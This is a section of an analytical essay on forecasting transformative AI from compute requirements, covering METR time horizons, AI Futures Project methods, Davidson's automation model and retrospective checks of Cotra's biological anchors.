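The Direct Approach has to argue from a model's loss to useful work. Some forecasters avoid that step by measuring the work itself. They record how well existing systems do a set of tasks, choose a level of performance that would count as the goal, and estimate how much more effective compute it would take to get there. If a measure of ability rises by s for every order of magnitude of effective compute, then

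log₁₀ R = log₁₀ E + (M* − M) / s.

R is the compute requirement, E is the effective compute of the best current system, M is that system's score, M* is the score at the goal, and s is the number of points gained per order of magnitude of effective compute. If s is 15 and the goal is 30 points away, R is 100 times E. Researchers can measure M and estimate s from past systems, but M* is a judgement about a system that doesn't exist yet.

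### How METR measures time horizons

The best-known measure of this kind is METR's time horizon. It is the length of the tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they take skilled humans. It is unrelated to Cotra's effective horizon length, which concerns feedback during training.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check whether an attempt succeeded. METR pays professionals to do each task as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. For some tasks it has no reliable human times and relies on expert estimates. An AI agent, which is a model with tools that let it act over many steps, then attempts each task six times. METR fits a logistic curve to the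 results, which can be written as

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^β).

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and β sets how fast that chance falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon H is the task length at which the chance is one half. The same curve gives horizons for other success rates. With β = 0.8, for example, a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours has an 80% horizon of about two hours.

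A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on two-hour tasks overall, but its success rate can vary widely from task to task. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

According to *METR Time Horizons*, METR had estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months, which is a little more than threefold growth a year, but by early 2026 they were growing about tenfold a year. As models improved, METR ran short of tasks that were hard enough. In January 2026 it increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31 (METR 2026), but its *Progress Report* (2026) soon described even the larger set as nearly saturated. Cotra (2026), who had by then joined METR, gives the estimated horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 in *I underestimated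 AI capabilities (again)* as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

METR's November 2026 report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, adds longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially.

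The growth rate is more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. The reanalysis couldn't test whether METR had hired more skilled people for the harder tasks, which would bias the growth rate.

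It is also unclear whether every doubling is an equal step in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) uses results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks to estimate how a task's difficulty for AI rises with the time it takes humans. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Outside that range, the relationship is close to METR's assumption. This is a reason to rely more on recent growth than on the whole record since 2019.

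### From a horizon to a compute requirement

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, uses METR's trend to estimate the compute needed for an Automated Coder, an AI that could replace the entire coding staff of a company developing advanced AI. The group's forecasters chose this approach because they considered benchmarks better evidence than comparisons with the brain. Each forecaster guessed what 80% time horizon such a system would have, and the model converts the increase needed to reach that horizon into effective compute.

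If horizons and effective compute both keep growing at their recent rates of about tenfold a year, a tenfold longer horizon takes about ten times the effective compute. Suppose the best system has an 80% horizon of two hours, and an Automated Coder needs one of a working year, or about 2,000 hours. The horizon has to grow a thousandfold, so an Automated Coder would need about a thousand times today's effective compute.

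The date in this example doesn't depend on compute. A thousandfold increase at tenfold a year takes three years, whether the forecaster extends the horizon directly or converts it into effective compute and back. The conversion matters only if the growth rate of effective compute changes. The AI Futures Model allows for such changes because investment or chip production might slow down, and AI systems might speed up research.

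Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, wondered whether a one-month horizon would be enough or a hundred-year one would be needed. These differ by a factor of 1,200, or about three orders of magnitude of effective compute in the simple conversion. That range is large, but much smaller than the 13 orders between Cotra's lifetime and evolution anchors. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that he cut his target from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him, which lowers the requirement by only half an order of magnitude.

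The shape of the trend can matter more. The AI Futures forecasters expect AI eventually to outperform people on tasks of any length. The horizon would then become infinite at some finite date, so each doubling must eventually take a smaller increase in effective compute than the one before. The table compares a trend in which every doubling takes the same number of orders of magnitude of effective compute with an example in which each takes 10% fewer than the last.

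| Horizon, starting from two hours | Doublings | Constant doublings (orders of magnitude) | Each doubling 10% easier (orders of magnitude) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working year | 10 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 working years | 20 | 6.0 | 2.6 |
| Unlimited | Infinite | Never reached | 3.0 |

If doublings get easier, the choice of target hardly matters, since even an unlimited horizon is only one order of magnitude beyond a working year. Otherwise, a forecaster who demands a very long horizon gets a much higher requirement. In the AI Futures forecast with Kokotajlo's settings, changing to constant doublings moved the Automated Coder's predicted arrival from 2029 to 2034, although the faster growth since 2024 would bring it back to 2030.

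The data don't show whether growth has a constant doubling time or follows a curve that reaches infinity. METR found that a constant doubling time fitted the results up to March 2025 much better. Growth has since sped up, which might be the start of such a curve. In December 2025, Kokotajlo thought the one-off gain from scaling up reinforcement learning was a more likely explanation. *METR Time Horizons* makes the same argument and predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027.

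### Coding speed-up and revenue

By August 2026 the AI Futures forecasters had stopped relying on time horizons alone. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it was unclear what time horizon an Automated Coder would have, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. People also disagreed strongly about whether doublings of the time horizon would get easier, which led to very different forecasts. The forecasters kept the time horizon as one way to set the requirement and added two others, coding speed-up and company revenue.

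Coding speed-up, their favourite, is how many times faster AI makes the software engineers at leading AI companies. A speed-up of 1 means no help, so the simple version of the method assumes that the speed-up minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's central estimates were a speed-up of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months, and a speed-up of 20 for an Automated Coder. The quantity that doubles must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes

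log₂(19) × 5 months = 4.25 × 5 months ≈ 21 months.

If effective compute grows tenfold a year, it grows by about 1.8 orders of magnitude in 21 months, so the requirement is roughly 60 times the effective compute of the best systems in August 2026. The table shows the result of changing one input at a time.

| Speed-up now | Speed-up at the goal | Doubling time (months) | Time to the goal (months) |
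|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 5 | 21 |
| 2 | 32 | 5 | 25 |
| 4 | 20 | 5 | 13 |
| 1.04 | 20 | 5 | 44 |
| 2 | 20 | 3.5 | 15 |

The goal matters less here than it does with constant horizon doublings. The full AI Futures Model implies a speed-up of 32 at the goal, which adds only about four months. Today's speed-up matters much more, because a value close to 1 leaves many more doublings. Nobody has measured it well. The speed-up reported in Anthropic's staff surveys rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, but an earlier METR trial found that developers overestimate how much AI helps them.

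A later METR trial found speed-ups between 1.04 and 1.2, which were probably too low. METR reported that some developers refused to take part, or left out some of their work, because they expected AI to make that work much faster. Others ran several agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long each task took.

The revenue method assumes that the leading AI developer's revenue grows exponentially as its systems improve. The forecasters measure improvement with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI fits the index to 59 benchmarks and reports scores for 264 models. It rescales each benchmark so that random guessing scores zero, and leaves out any model with fewer than four results. METR's time horizons are one of the 59 inputs, so the index and the time horizons aren't independent evidence of the same trend.

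Revenue had grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the index, and the leading systems were gaining about 15 points a year. If an Automated Coder would appear when revenue reached ten times today's level, it would be 15 points, or about a year, away. The forecasters have to guess how much revenue would correspond to an Automated Coder. Revenue also depends on a company's profit margins and how much computing power it uses to serve customers, neither of which measures ability.

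Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him nearly the same date. He had guessed the inputs before calculating the results, so he probably didn't adjust them to make the dates agree. But he chose all the inputs himself, and all three methods use the same projection of effective compute, so the agreement is weaker evidence than three independent measurements would be.

In the August revision, the forecasters also changed their website to show the Epoch index by default instead of effective compute, partly because the idea that training compute is a single number that determines ability "seems increasingly fraught". Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, which pretraining laws leave out, are good reasons for that doubt. But the model treats the index as a linear function of the logarithm of effective compute, so it still assumes that one number is enough to determine ability.

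### How much work can AI already automate?

Davidson's 2023 model measures progress by the share of tasks that AI can automate, weighted by their economic value in 2020. An AI counts as able to automate a task if organisations could profitably adapt their work to it within a year. In the original model, full automation required 10^36 FLOP with 2022 algorithms. Davidson, like Cotra, based this requirement on comparisons with the brain rather than on measurements of existing systems.

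Crox's 2025 update replaced that figure with an estimate based on what AI could do in late 2024. It combines three numbers:

- The best systems of late 2024 had used about 10^27 effective FLOP, in terms of 2022 algorithms.
- They could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks.
- Going from 1% to 100% takes six orders of magnitude of effective compute, with two of them needed to reach 20%.

A simple interpolation reproduces the result. If each doubling of the automated share between 1% and 20% takes the same amount of extra compute, a system at 2.5% has covered 0.6 of the six orders. That leaves 5.4, and

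10^27 × 10^5.4 ≈ 2 × 10^32 FLOP.

This is almost four orders of magnitude below Davidson's original figure. Crox also considered more and less optimistic inputs. The same interpolation gives the requirement in the top row of the table.

| Share automated in late 2024 | Gap from 1% to 100% (orders of magnitude) | Requirement (FLOP, 2022 algorithms) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.5 | 2 × 10^30 |
| 2.5% | 6 | 2 × 10^32 |
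| 1% | 8 | 10^35 |

According to Crox, it is hard to estimate from data what share of a researcher's job a company could hand over to AI. The evidence included METR tests in which AI matched researchers who had about four hours for a task, but benchmark results don't measure that share.

The gap affects the estimate more than the share does. Davidson based the gap on seven considerations, one of which was how animals' behaviour changes with brain size, so the estimate starts from deployed systems but relies partly on biology to get from there to full automation. Crox also mentioned a gap of 12 orders of magnitude as possible. With a 2.5% share, that would put the requirement at about 6 × 10^37 FLOP, higher than Davidson's original estimate.

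### Benchmarks and real work

Most of these methods rely at least partly on tests, which can overstate how much useful work a system can do. METR gives several reasons why an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean that AI can do a day of anyone's job. The horizon is based on how long tasks take people who are new to a project, while employees already know their code and colleagues. Most jobs also involve other people and goals that a program can't score. METR also found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their results drop substantially when people judge the whole piece of work.

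Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that score highest on Epoch's index.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons derived from the Epoch index with data that OpenAI and Google published about their own use of AI. At 80% success, the derived horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. Some difference is expected, because METR designed its tasks to need little background knowledge.

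The effect on the requirement depends on whether the difference is growing. At recent growth rates, a constant factor of 33 adds about 1.5 orders of magnitude of effective compute, or a year and a half. Naam found that OpenAI's internal horizon had also grown much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the benchmark trend implied. If that continues, the benchmark gives the wrong s as well as the wrong M, and the error in the requirement increases with the distance to the goal. But four months of data from one company is weak evidence of a long-term trend.

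### Coding as a stand-in for other work

An Automated Coder isn't transformative AI, and most of the data behind these estimates come from programming. METR found similar exponential growth in other fields, but expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude. If the horizon for an essential kind of work is a thousand times shorter than for coding, and grows at the same rate, AI needs about three more orders of magnitude of effective compute for that work than for coding.

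AI ability may not grow at the same rate on all kinds of task. Epoch AI found that recent progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and reinforcement learning works well. METR's November report includes some tasks that depend on judgement. According to Newsroom America, models designed new AI evaluations for METR, and its staff considered none useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

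The AI Futures forecasters give coding a special role because it is part of AI research. In their model, automated coding speeds up research, which produces systems with better research taste (skill at choosing and interpreting experiments). Those systems improve AI further until it can do nearly everything else. Coding therefore doesn't have to resemble other work, as long as automating it speeds up AI research enough to make up for the difference.

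Some evidence now suggests that AI speeds up research considerably. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Even the most aggressive version of their August forecast had given this less than a 4% chance.

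The forecasters then kept only the simulated futures that matched the new estimate. In these, the median date for an AI that could replace all of a company's human researchers was February 2027, which implies that such an AI would need not much more effective compute than developers already have. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. The forecasters published quickly and warned of possible errors. Outsiders also can't check the main input, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) had found most informative.

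In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) concluded that full automation of AI research was closer than he had thought, but he was less sure that progress would keep accelerating afterwards. A twofold speed-up means that a shortage of computing power for experiments does not yet prevent extra research labour from helping much, but it could later. Many algorithmic advances may also work only at larger scales. If so, automated researchers would need ever larger training runs to keep improving AI, and could not reduce the physical compute requirement as quickly as the recent acceleration suggests.

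## How the forecasts have fared since 2020

A compute-based forecast can give the wrong date if it is wrong about either how much compute transformative AI requires or how fast effective compute will grow. Data since 2020 provide a good test of the growth assumptions but a much weaker test of the requirement, because nobody has yet built a transformative system to show how much compute one takes.

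### Dates from before 2020

Even the oldest of these forecasts is hard to score. Yudkowsky treats Moravec's 1988 book as a prediction of human-level AI in 2010, the year Moravec expected supercomputers to match the brain's speed. Moravec's defenders call this a misreading, citing a section heading in the book that puts human equivalence 40 years away, in 2028. They add that Moravec thought progress depended on the computers most researchers could use, which were closer to personal computers than to supercomputers.

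Only the 2010 date has failed. It assumes that the compute needed to run a mind is also enough to create one. A computer running at 10^13 operations per second, the speed Yudkowsky attributes to Moravec's book, would need about 300 years to perform the 10^23 FLOP used to train GPT-3.

Two later forecasters chose dates close to Moravec's 2028. The inventor Ray Kurzweil has predicted since 1999 that machines will match human intelligence by 2029. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, expected human-level AI in about 2028 and thought 2025 was the most likely single year. These dates look better now than Cotra's median of 2052. But an accurate date is weak evidence for the compute requirement behind it, because a forecaster who underestimates both the requirement and the growth of compute can still get the date right.

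### Cotra's revisions

Cotra shortened her forecast by about ten years in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022).

| Transformative AI by | Probability in 2020 | Probability in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | About 8% | 15% |
| 2036 | 15% | 35% |
| 2040 | Below 50% | 50% |
| 2050 | About 50% | 60% |

Her main reasons concerned how capable a model would need to be. In 2020 she had imagined a model that could do nearly everything a remote worker can, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought a model that could automate most AI research would be enough, because the resulting systems would soon automate the rest. For example, if people needed ten years to get from AI that can do AI research to AI that can do science generally, and automated AI research made the field ten times faster, that step would take one year.

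She also doubted that such a model would have to learn new skills as efficiently as people do. That supposed requirement had been her main argument for long effective horizons. She gave explicit weight to a language model of roughly brain size with a horizon of one second, compared with a median of 32 seconds in her earlier short-horizon anchor.

Changes to the growth assumptions came lower on her list. She now expected investment in research to rise and AI to speed up some of the work. She also found that she had underestimated how many FLOP a dollar bought in 2020 by nearly a factor of ten. At the 0.4 orders of magnitude a year in her forecast, that correction equals about two and a half years of growth.

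Cotra said that most of the changes came from further thought and discussion, not from events. The 2022 revision therefore mostly reflects a changed judgement about how much compute is needed, and partly a change in the milestone being forecast.

One update instead raised Cotra's estimate of the compute required. Hoffmann and colleagues had found that training data should grow in proportion to model size, not as its 0.8 power. Cotra's calculation starts from a model of a fixed size, so the finding meant that the model needed more data and therefore more compute. Commenters objected that the finding had reduced the compute needed to reach any given loss. Both conclusions follow from their starting points. But the disagreement exposes a weakness in Cotra's method, because an estimate that rises when training methods improve depends heavily on the assumption that the model must be about as large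 as the brain comparison implies.

By 2026 Cotra was forecasting measured abilities. In January she predicted that the longest time horizon on METR's software tasks would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, up from about five. In February METR already estimated about 12 hours for a new model. In March she called her forecast much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year. She also gave a 10% chance that AI would fully automate AI research by then. Her January forecast, which used no estimate of compute, had underestimated the speed of progress.

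Forecasters have also overestimated the pace of AI progress. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, described rapid progress through 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project's forecasters found that the measurable quantities had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace.

### Why effective compute grew faster than expected

In its 2026 review of Cotra's forecast, Astral Codex Ten used a comparison Crox made with Epoch AI's data. Effective compute had grown about 10.7-fold a year, while Cotra and Davidson had expected about 3.6-fold. They were fairly close on spending and the price of computation, but ignored longer training runs. Their largest error was in algorithmic progress, which cut the compute needed threefold a year instead of the 1.3-fold they expected. Measured in orders of magnitude, that error accounts for about three quarters of the shortfall.

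The 3.6-fold figure is approximate. It equals the review's figure for actual growth in physical compute, and Crox put the original rate in Davidson's model at about 2.5-fold. Cotra's rate also changed over time, because she expected spending to jump early and then grow more slowly after 2025. By any of these figures, effective compute grew much faster than the forecasts assumed.

Cotra took her rate of algorithmic progress mainly from a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown. They retrained six image classifiers dating from 2012 to 2019 until each matched the 2012 model AlexNet on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The newest classifier needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, so the compute required halved about every 16 months. Christiano's summary of an older study of six fields gave halving times of 13 to 36 months.

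Cotra then assumed slower algorithmic progress than the ImageNet study had found, with halving times of two to three and a half years, depending on the anchor. She reasoned that researchers could work directly on a narrow test such as ImageNet, but not on a transformative task that no model could yet perform. Such a task might also need separate advances in areas like vision, language and movement. She warned that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model, and that many readers would want to change her numbers.

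Her adjustment caused the smaller part of the error. A halving time of 16 months is a gain of about 1.7-fold a year, and using it unchanged would have closed only about a third of the gap between 1.3-fold and threefold, measured in orders of magnitude. The rest of the error comes from using ImageNet as a guide to the most advanced AI. Matching a 2012 ImageNet classifier was an easy target by 2019, and Astral Codex Ten explains that measured progress is much slower on easy targets, where researchers have already found most of the savings, than on hard ones.

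Cotra also assumed a limit on how far algorithms could improve by 2100. The limit was about two orders of magnitude for the lifetime and short-horizon anchors, three for the genome and medium-horizon anchors, and up to five for the others. Threefold progress each year for six years comes to 2.9 orders of magnitude. If that rate is right, the field has already made more progress than she allowed the lifetime and short-horizon anchors by 2100.

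### Rerunning Davidson's model

Crox also put newer numbers into Davidson's model, which had predicted full automation of the economy in about 2040. The model then gave a date of about 2030. Astral Codex Ten presents the new date as the result of using Epoch's data, but Crox had also lowered the compute requirement from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP with 2022 algorithms.

| Version of Davidson's model | Full automation |
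|---|---|
| Original | About 2040 |
| New growth rates only | Late 2034 |
| Lower requirement only | 2032 |
| Both changes | Late 2028 |

The headline date of 2030 is an average of this central case and more and less optimistic ones. The lower compute requirement by itself moved the date further than the faster growth did. The rerun therefore gives little support to the view that the older models were wrong only about growth.

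### Which anchors have developers passed?

Comparing a later training run with Cotra's anchors means converting it to 2020 algorithms. The largest known run, for Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If algorithms improved threefold a year for six years, a run of that size in 2026 is worth

5 × 10^26 × 3^6 ≈ 4 × 10^29 FLOP

in 2020 terms. Grok 4 dates from 2025, so it gets only five years of progress and comes to about 10^29. Companies may have trained larger models since without publishing the figures.

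| Anchor | Cotra's median (FLOP) | Position of a 4 × 10^29 run (orders of magnitude) | Years to reach at 10.7-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 | 1.6 above | Passed |
| Short horizon | 10^31 | 1.4 below | 1.4 |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 3.9 below | 3.8 |
| Medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 4.9 below | 4.8 |
| Long horizon | 10^38 | 8.4 below | 8.2 |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 11.4 below | 11.1 |

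The lifetime anchor is the only one any developer has passed, and several probably have. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected that ten notable models would exceed 10^26 FLOP by 2026. With 2026 algorithms, even the smallest of these would be equivalent to about 7 × 10^28 FLOP on Cotra's scale. The one-second horizon she added in 2022 brings another anchor within reach. Dividing the short-horizon median by 32 gives about 3 × 10^29 FLOP, though multiplying her central inputs gives about 7 × 10^30.

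AI at this level of compute is economically important but not transformative. It can prove long-standing mathematical conjectures, complete software tasks that take a skilled person many hours, and speed up AI research. But it fell short of Epoch's employees in Hong's tests, and world output has grown far more slowly than Epoch's definition of transformative AI requires.

The lifetime anchor has not quite failed, because after Cotra's adjustments half of its probability lay above 10^28 FLOP. A stricter version, in which 10^24 FLOP is enough because a child needs no more, has clearly failed for the training methods developers have used.

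Astral Codex Ten argues that the short-horizon ("seconds") anchor is ruled out because METR has shown that models can already do most tasks that take people seconds. This confuses METR's time horizon with Cotra's effective horizon length. A model that gets feedback every few seconds may still learn to do work that takes days. Testing the short-horizon anchor means finding out whether about 10^31 FLOP is enough to train transformative AI, and no known training run has used that much.

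The conversion itself is very rough. Nobody has trained a model on 4 × 10^29 FLOP with 2020 methods, so nobody can check what it would do. The result also depends heavily on the assumed rate of algorithmic progress:

- At 1.3-fold a year, the run is worth 2 × 10^27 FLOP and falls short of the lifetime median.
- At 1.7-fold, the ImageNet rate, it is worth about 10^28 and just reaches that median.
- At tenfold, which is within the range of published estimates, it is worth 5 × 10^32 and has passed the short-horizon median too.

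### One wrong input, or an unknown requirement?

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, argues that Cotra built the right kind of model but got the date wrong because one input, algorithmic progress, was far off. Progress since 2020 has come largely from more compute and has followed fairly smooth trends. He also thinks her anchors fit how far AI has come and how far it still seems to have to go.

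Alexander's arithmetic holds up for Cotra's own forecast. The middle of her distribution lies near the medium-horizon anchor, at 3 × 10^34 FLOP. Growth of 10.7-fold a year from 4 × 10^29 FLOP in 2026 would reach that level in about 2031. Correcting the growth rate therefore makes her median about twenty years earlier without changing the compute requirement, provided that spending can keep rising at its recent rate.

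Critics reply that this calculation assumes the compute requirement, which was the hard part to estimate. They note that Kokotajlo, who praised Cotra's framework, replaced her anchors with his own estimate of the compute needed. Kokotajlo recalls adjusting each of Cotra's inputs when the report came out and getting a median forecast of about 2030. One critic asked why anyone should trust a method that can give either 2030 or 2050, depending on the user's intuitions. Kokotajlo answered that working through the model had changed his intuitions, and that he used it to refine them.

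Another objection is that multiplying rough guesses is much less reliable when one of them could be wrong by many orders of magnitude, as Cotra's horizon length and model size could be. If five guesses are each off by only about a factor of two, the errors partly cancel and the product is typically off by less than a factor of five. Averaging several anchors helps only if at least some of them are close to the truth.

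One commenter suspected that social pressure had influenced Cotra's date, and that if she had used a faster rate of algorithmic progress, she might have adjusted something else to keep the date respectable. Alexander thought this unlikely, because the ImageNet study was almost the only evidence available on that rate. Cotra's 2022 revision shows that a reasonable person could have reached a much earlier date by changing other inputs. This is evidence that the method constrains the date only loosely, but it isn't evidence that she was biased.

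Some readers noticed both problems early. A commenter on *Draft report on AI timelines* called the report the best thing written on the subject, but thought the compute requirement should be substantially lower and worried that it might fall faster than Cotra projected.

The blogger nostalgebraist argued that Cotra's forecast mostly restated an assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper. With no further improvement in hardware prices, the model gave a 34% chance of transformative AI by 2100, compared with 52% for an improvement of about 860-fold and 78% for Cotra's full projection of nearly ten million-fold. A defender of the report replied that these results are roughly what one should expect, because the report spreads its estimate of the compute required over some 20 orders of magnitude, so each further tenfold improvement adds about six percentage points. That answers the charge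 that the results make no sense. Nostalgebraist also complained that the forecast of algorithmic progress came from one paper on image classifiers, and this turned out to be the more important criticism.

Hobbhahn's 2022 post, *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, changed both the compute requirement in Cotra's forecast and the rate at which it falls. He assumed that algorithmic progress halves the requirement every 1.3 to 1.6 years. This is a 1.5-fold to 1.7-fold improvement a year, still far below the later estimate of threefold. He also assumed that a transformative model would run at about a third of the brain's speed, whereas Cotra had assumed ten times the brain's speed. In her formula for the neural network anchors, that change alone lowers training compute by about 2.7 orders of magnitude. His best-guess median was 2036, and a more aggressive version gave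 2032.

By December 2023 Hobbhahn thought even the aggressive version of the forecast was too slow. He had also withdrawn his assumption that hardware would improve more slowly, the only change that had made his forecast later, because he had not accounted for the lower-precision arithmetic that AI chips now use. He was right about the direction of the error in the estimate of algorithmic progress, but much of the reason his date was earlier was that he assumed a lower compute requirement, which later data have not tested.

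Hobbhahn also criticised Cotra for entering growth rates as single values. Her distribution included many orders of magnitude of uncertainty about the compute requirement but almost none about algorithmic progress. Alexander thinks that using a range for algorithmic progress might have shown how much the forecast date depended on it. Cotra's forecast gave less than a 10% chance to transformative AI arriving as early as many forecasters now consider most likely.

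### The Direct Approach so far

The Direct Approach is newer, and the dates it forecasts are still in the future. With its default settings, Epoch AI's interactive model gives a high probability of transformative AI by 2050, and different versions have had medians from 2033 to 2054. This range is so wide that almost any outcome would be consistent with the method's forecasts.

The method's implications for present models can be compared with what those models do. A training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP is worth about 4 × 10^28 FLOP in 2022 terms if algorithmic efficiency has tripled each year for the four years since. With a slowdown of 50, a human judge should need about 2,000 tokens to recognise the model's writing under the published constants, or 4,000 under the refitted ones, both shorter than an average scientific paper. If this length measured how long a model can reason like an expert, no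 model trained with this much compute should be able to sustain such reasoning for a whole paper.

AI systems have already gone beyond that in mathematics and programming. This doesn't refute the Direct Approach, because its result is an upper bound and developers also trained these systems in other ways, including reinforcement learning. But it suggests that the bound is loose for work whose results a computer can check. The bound may be tighter for work that depends on judgement, where models still fall short of employees.

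### Evidence about the requirement itself

Most of the evidence since 2020, including the retrospective comparison, concerns how spending, prices and algorithms have changed. The comparison's results would have been the same whether a transformative model needs 10^30 or 10^40 FLOP, so it doesn't test estimates of how much compute such a model needs.

The absence of transformative AI so far is only weak evidence about how much compute it needs. Cotra's distribution gave roughly a 10% chance that 4 × 10^29 FLOP would be enough, so reaching that level without a transformation was the likely outcome. This outcome rules out only the lowest part of the range and counts most against the lifetime anchor, which had 5% of the weight.

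Models' capabilities at this level might be more informative, but the anchors make almost no predictions about them. Cotra said in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* that she was unsure what her framework implied for near-term progress. She compared the problem to asking how well a mouse would write code if people had bred mice for coding over thousands of years. Without such predictions, impressive results can only make her higher anchors seem less necessary, not confirm one anchor over another.

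The strongest evidence that Cotra's central requirement was too high comes from the recent acceleration of AI research. Forecasts based on this acceleration predict that AI will fully replace human AI researchers between early 2027 and mid-2028. At current growth rates, effective compute would then be between about 6 × 10^29 and 10^31 FLOP in 2020 terms, which is three to five orders of magnitude below the middle of Cotra's distribution. By the lower bar she adopted in 2022, her estimate of the requirement would then have been far off, as well as her estimate of growth. But these are only forecasts, and if the replacement doesn't come until the early 2030s, her 2020 requirement could be about right.

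## What observations would count against each method

When Barnett and Besiroglu introduced the Direct Approach, they objected that forecasts based on biology estimate the compute needed for human-level AI but predict nothing about earlier systems, so nobody can check them against past results. They also objected that Cotra's estimates span more than 20 orders of magnitude.

A wide forecast can be wrong, but it is hard to prove wrong. Suppose one forecaster spreads probability evenly over 20 orders of magnitude and another spreads it evenly over four of those. The first gives each order 5% and the second gives each 25%. If the true requirement lies in the narrow range, the second forecaster gave the correct order five times as much probability as the first. If it lies elsewhere in the wide range, the second forecaster gave it no probability and was wrong, while the first still looks reasonable.

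Both complaints are fair criticisms of the output of Cotra's model. But her inputs are easier to test, because researchers can compare neural networks with animals whose brains are small enough for current computers to match.

With its original inputs, the Direct Approach gives a forecast as wide as Cotra's, but it also predicts how much of an existing model's writing a judge must read to tell that a model wrote it. Each prediction depends on the slowdown factor. With results for only one model, a forecaster can choose whatever slowdown fits, so a test needs results for at least two models. Liu (2024) explains in *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test* that halving a model's excess loss should double the length of text for which it escapes detection. If the length grew by only half, the formula would be wrong. In 2023, Barnett and Besiroglu acknowledged that their method had not yet been tested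 empirically.

### Bees and image classifiers

Cotra supported her use of the brain's speed partly by claiming that computer vision models were about as capable as bees at visual tasks and used a similar amount of compute. Eleni Shor, an Open Philanthropy intern, checked this claim in *How does bee learning compare with machine learning* (posted under the username guicost), using one of the hardest tasks bees can do, classifying images after seeing very few examples.

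The bee results came from a 2004 experiment in which each bee flew into a maze, saw a sample image, and then chose among four others. If it landed on the right one, it got sugar water. Over three days of training, the bees learned to find an exact copy of the sample. The experimenters then tested them with new images, where the right choice was a different picture of the same kind of thing, such as another landscape or another plant stem.

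Shor compared the bees with a 2019 image classifier that had one example of each category.

| | Bees | Image classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Number of choices | 4 | 5 |
| Accuracy | 60% (equivalent to about 55% with five choices) | 73% |
| Image size (pixels) | About 20 × 20 | 32 × 32 |
| FLOP per image | 2 × 10^10 | 2 × 10^7 |

The bee estimate uses Carlsmith's method. A bee has about a million neurons and a billion synapses, which gives roughly 10^10 FLOP per second. Shor assumed that a third of the brain works on the task and that a choice takes five seconds, a figure Shor called somewhat arbitrary.

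On these numbers, bees use about 1,000 times as much compute as the classifier. Given the uncertainty about brains, Shor thought this gap was small enough to lend some support to Cotra's approach. If a transformative model also needed only a thousandth of the brain's computing speed, Cotra's median date would move from about 2050 to 2035. Shor recommended moving it only to 2045.

Recent AI development gives a further reason not to take the factor of 1,000 at face value. Cotra assumed ten times the brain's speed. Assuming a thousandth of the brain's speed instead would lower the model's speed by four orders of magnitude and, by her formula, its training compute by about seven. The medium-horizon anchor would fall from 3 × 10^34 to about 2 × 10^27 FLOP. Developers have probably passed that level, measured in 2020 algorithms, without producing transformative AI.

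The comparison also favours the classifier, which only classifies images. A bee uses the same visual system to detect movement and judge distance, and it may recognise the right image but fly somewhere else. One commenter allowed for this by reducing the factor from 1,000 to 20. The task may also need much less of the bee's brain than Shor assumed. The University of Sheffield's *New study revealing bees' secret to super-efficient learning could revolutionise AI* describes a digital model of a bee's brain, which suggests that bees can solve complex visual tasks with very few cells because their flight movements simplify what they see.

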